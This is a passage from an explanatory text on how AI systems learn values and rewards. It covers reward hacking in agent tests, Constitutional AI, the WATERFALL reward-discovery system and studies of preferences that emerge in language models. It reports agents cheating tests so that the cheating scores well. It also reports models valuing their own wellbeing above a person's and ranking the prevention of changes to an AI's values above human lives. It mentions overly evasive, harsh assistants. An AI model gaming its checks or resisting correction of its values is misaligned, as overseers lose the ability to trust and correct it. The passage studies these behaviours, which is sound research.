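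The smaller figure is the better guide to honest work, but it may be too low, because the agent might have been able to complete some of the other 30 tasks properly. A reward model trained on the results of such tests would also learn to score the cheating highly, unless someone had first marked it as failure. Designers can usually repair a test once they know how an agent cheated, but Marklund and colleagues point out that there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

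### Signs that a signal is failing

Developers can watch for several warning signs while they optimise against a learned signal or a written test.

| What the developers notice | What they should do |
|---|---|
| The score keeps rising, but people don't rate the new outputs any higher | Stop, return to the version that people rated highest, and collect ratings of recent outputs before continuing |
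| The winning scores are far above any score in the reward model's training data | Have people examine those outputs before training on them |
| Several reward models disagree about the top outputs | Use the lowest score or ask a person |
| The policy has moved much further from the original, with no new preference data | Strengthen the penalty for moving away |
| The score stays high after the agent undoes its progress, or when the camera can't see the result | Use the score only to compare finished attempts, with a clear view of the result |
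| The result depends on whether suspicious successes count | Report both figures, repair the test and run it again |

Checking the ratings is most useful for the highest-scoring outputs. In the example with wild errors, a random sample of 100 answers contains one wild error on average, while the ten highest-scoring of the 1,000 answers contain about five. If a person examines those ten and picks the one with the highest true value, that value averages about 2.8, compared with 0.03 if the program picks the answer with the top score.

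That assumes the person can recognise the best answer, and even then the check can fail if the search is too large. With 10,000 answers, nearly fifty would have wild errors large enough to score above every ordinary answer. The ten highest-scoring answers would then all have wild errors, and the best of them would be worth only about 1.5. The developers would have to examine more answers or search through fewer.

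## Checking what the programmer still supplies

Suppose someone claims that a system learns its own values. To check the claim, we can ask who made each of six choices:

1. Data: which situations, examples or comparisons did the system learn from, and whose judgements do they record?
2. Candidate functions: which utility or reward functions could the system have ended up with?
3. Model of the human: how does the system get from what people do or say to what they value?
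4. Loss for fitting: what makes one candidate a better fit than another?
5. Scale: how does the system compare a gain of one kind with a loss of another?
6. Test of success: how does anyone decide that the learned values are good enough?

For each choice, we then ask whether a different choice would have changed what the system values. Swapping the ordinary model of the tea drinker for the perverse one reversed the drinker's inferred values. A different learning rate in the two-room building would only have changed how fast the estimates settled. If another program made the choice, as often happens with language models, we ask the same six questions about that program.

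Some of these choices are easy to miss because they look like ordinary engineering. Suppose a social media company wants to show less clickbait. Its programmers pick some examples, record how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find posts with similar engagement. They label the clear hits and misses, retrain the network, and repeat until it works well enough. They may also look inside the network and remove features that seem irrelevant.

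At every stage, the programmers have to recognise clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people tend to click on but wouldn't really want to see, so a programmer who labels a post is judging other people's preferences. Labelling photos for a dog detector doesn't require this kind of judgement, because whether a photo shows a dog doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's preferences can't be inferred from behaviour such as clicking without further assumptions.

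The programmers' assumptions will often be good, because people tend to read each other's wishes in similar ways. These assumptions are most likely to be wrong when the users differ from the programmers, or when new kinds of post appear. A programmer who thinks of the work as debugging may not notice either situation.

### A language model trained on AI feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts intended to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a language model wrote the rest. The assistant answered each prompt, then criticised and revised its answer four times, using written principles drawn at random from a list of 16. The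 researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model used a written principle to choose the better one. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the assistant to score well on it. Crowdworkers who compared assistants judged this one significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback alone.

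The researchers say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They also accept that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if these remain hidden. But 16 short principles contain little detail about what is harmful, and using more of them didn't improve the harmlessness scores of revised answers. The feedback model probably got most of the detail from its training text, whose writers had their own views about what a wise person would say.

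The choice of scale is easier to overlook. When the feedback model reasoned before judging, it gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With the usual comparison loss, the best-fitting gap between two answers' scores is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 for a label of 99% and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for a label of 60%, so the limit shrinks this gap about elevenfold. The limit applied to the harmlessness labels but not to the human helpfulness labels, so it may also have changed the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

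The researchers adopted the limit because it improved the assistant's behaviour, which they could judge only by a standard outside the reward model. They applied such a standard again when too much training made some assistants overly harsh, or led them to add stock phrases about how valued the user was. The researchers disliked these answers and rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction.

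They also changed the instructions for the crowdworkers who tested the assistant. In earlier work they had asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which favoured assistants that refused to discuss sensitive subjects. This time they told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They believe this narrowed the measured difference in harmlessness between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

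### Discovering rewards without a stated goal

*WATERFALL* describes a system that comes closer to finding its own goals. Unlike Eureka and RF-Agent, the reward-writing programs discussed earlier, it receives no task description or score for success. It shows a vision-language model pictures of a simulated environment and the code that lists what an agent there can observe and do.

The model writes ten reward programs, each in a different persona that favours, for example, cautious design or exploration. A separate agent trains on each program. At intervals, a vision-language model compares recordings of two agents at a time and picks the better one, in a tournament of up to five rounds that ranks all the agents. A model is then called again to keep, drop or rewrite each reward program, and a rewrite can borrow from up to three of the top-ranked programs.

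In one environment, an agent has to find a key, unlock a second chamber, and collect a mirror to defeat a guardian that blocks a treasure chest. A decoy chest near the start ends the episode. The researchers hid a reward for reaching the real chest and used it only to score the results.

WATERFALL did better than its rivals in the environments where such objects stay hidden until the agent finds them, even though several rivals received a description of the task and the researchers used the hidden score to pick each rival's best reward program. In one test, the judge's verdict matched the hidden score in 169 of 180 comparisons. Of the 11 agents that the system marked as finished in the main experiments, 10 passed a later check.

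The judge could recognise success without being given a description of it because it had already learned from human pictures and text what people usually do with keys, doors and treasure chests. If the hidden score had rewarded agents for leaving the real chest alone, WATERFALL's best agents would have failed. Agents never train on that score, so WATERFALL would have received the same information and still trained them to reach the chest. Its results therefore show that it can find a goal that people would consider natural in such a place. *WATERFALL* acknowledges that observations don't identify a unique intended reward, and claims that the method needs "minimal" rather than "zero" knowledge of what things mean.

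The table applies the six questions to both systems.

| Question | Assistant trained on AI feedback | WATERFALL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Researchers assembled the prompts. People judged helpfulness and a language model judged harm. | Researchers built the environments. The agents gathered experience in them. |
| Candidate functions | Any scoring that the researchers' neural network can represent | Any reward program that a pretrained model can write with the supplied code, starting from ten supplied personas |
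| Model of the human | Crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer. The feedback model judges what a wise and ethical person would say. | None stated. The judge relies on what it learned in pretraining about how people pursue goals. |
| Loss for fitting | A standard loss for comparisons | Wins in a tournament whose rules the researchers wrote |
| Scale | The researchers' mixture of data and, in one version, their limit on the labels | Weights that the model writes into each reward program |
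| Test of success | Crowdworkers following the researchers' instructions | A hidden reward that the researchers wrote |
| What the system learned | How to apply the principles to new conversations | Which behaviour the judge would count as progress, and a reward that teaches it |

### The regress argument

In both systems, people supplied the final test of success. One might suspect that this is unavoidable, for the following reason:

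1. A system that learns a utility function ends up with one out of many that it could have learned.
2. To select one, it needs a criterion of success.
3. The criterion says how badly each candidate does, so it is itself a loss function.
4. The system either learned this loss function or received it from outside.
5. If the system learned it, steps 1 to 3 apply to that learning as well.
6. The series can't go back forever, because the system began learning at some point.
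7. Therefore, every system that learns a utility function starts with a loss function that it didn't learn.

The assistant trained on AI feedback fits this pattern. Its reward came from a reward model, which learned from the feedback model's judgements. The feedback model had learned to predict text by minimising −log₂ p, a formula that a person wrote.

One reply is that a programmer can supply a procedure without supplying its result. The code that inferred the tea drinker's values would have inferred the opposite values from a coffee drinker, and its programmer didn't need to know which person would use it. This reply is right, and it limits what the argument proves. The loss function in step 7 may only measure how well a candidate fits the evidence, in which case the values come mainly from the people who provided the evidence.

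A procedure for learning utilities can still influence the result. Suppose three residents rate two park plans on a scale from 0 to 10. Plan A gets 0, 6 and 6, and plan B gets 5 from everyone. A reward model that minimises squared error learns the means, which are 4 for A and 5 for B, so it ranks B first. One that minimises absolute error learns the medians, which are 6 for A and 5 for B, so it ranks A first. The programmer's choice of error measure therefore determines which plan ranks first, though the programmer may not have seen either plan.

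Another reply is that a scoring rule for predictions expresses no view of what is good. The park example doesn't refute this, because the model there had to reduce three ratings to one number. If it instead predicts how likely each rating is, both −log p and squared error on the probabilities favour a forecast of two thirds for a 6 on plan A, since two thirds of the residents gave it that rating. These rules reward accuracy whatever the residents want. But to choose a park from the forecast, someone still has to decide whose ratings count and whether one resident's 0 should outweigh two 6s.

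Natural selection is a more serious challenge, because it shows that values can arise without a designer choosing them. Rats that sought water left more offspring, and nobody had to compare them with a standard. Step 2 is therefore false if a criterion has to be chosen by somebody.

But natural selection favours whatever values happen to spread. A designer who wants a robot that tidies the house has to test for tidiness, and researchers who evolved rewards in simulations wrote either a fitness score or the rules of the simulated world. The regress argument should therefore claim only that designers who want a system to have particular values need some way to tell whether it has them, since unintended values can arise without such a test.

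### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Language models may already have values of this unintended kind. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

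They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their formula, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

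Larger models made more consistent choices. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models' preferences between lotteries also fit expected utility more closely. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

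Developers would be unlikely to write down some of the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The same model placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers suggest that models get similar preferences because they train on overlapping text.

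However, a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices is fairly weak evidence of values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement.

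Across 16 model configurations, the choices followed this rule in only 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models could identify the better version, since they chose it 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

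This test is strict, because a single dip among the seven versions counts as failure. If dips were independent, a dip at about one step in twelve would be enough to produce the average score of 59.5%. But a model that ignored the differences and chose the same way for all seven versions would get a perfect score. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, so its 80.1% may partly reflect insensitivity to the differences. The results are good evidence that the models' preferences are less orderly than the low rate of cycles suggests, but they don't rank the models reliably.

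### Whether the preferences persist and affect behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences held when the wording or language changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead, asking five models to choose between 50 outcomes either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

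The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates changed more, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but for none when it had no context.

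A model may therefore consistently prefer curing a disease to losing money, but have no fixed number of dollars it would trade for a life. Trhlik and colleagues don't establish whether a new context changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the related explanation that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does.

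Most of this evidence concerns what *Alignment Revisited* (2025) calls stated preferences, which are answers to general questions, rather than revealed preferences, which appear in concrete decisions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

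Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, its entry won 76.8% of the time against one written without that encouragement, so the models could write better entries and the judges could recognize them.

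Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause, so consequences can affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The unintended preferences had no such effect in this experiment, but they might still affect other behaviour, such as the advice a model gives. The free answers about paintings and similar subjects suggest that preferences can guide a choice even if they don't motivate better work.

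### Having preferences and having the intended ones

Perfectly coherent preferences might still be terrible, because reversing all of an agent's preferences leaves them just as coherent. Tests of coherence, stability and influence on behaviour can show whether a system has preferences. To find out whether those preferences are the intended ones, someone has to compare them with what people want.

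Mazeika and colleagues made such a comparison when they called unequal values for human lives undesirable. They also tried to correct the models' preferences by training the models to match a citizens' assembly simulated with profiles from US census data. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

The six questions apply to this correction too. The original preferences emerged without anyone choosing them, but the researchers chose the assembly as the standard, the United States as its population, and the method for collecting its members' views. With a different population or a panel of experts, they might have trained the same model towards different values.
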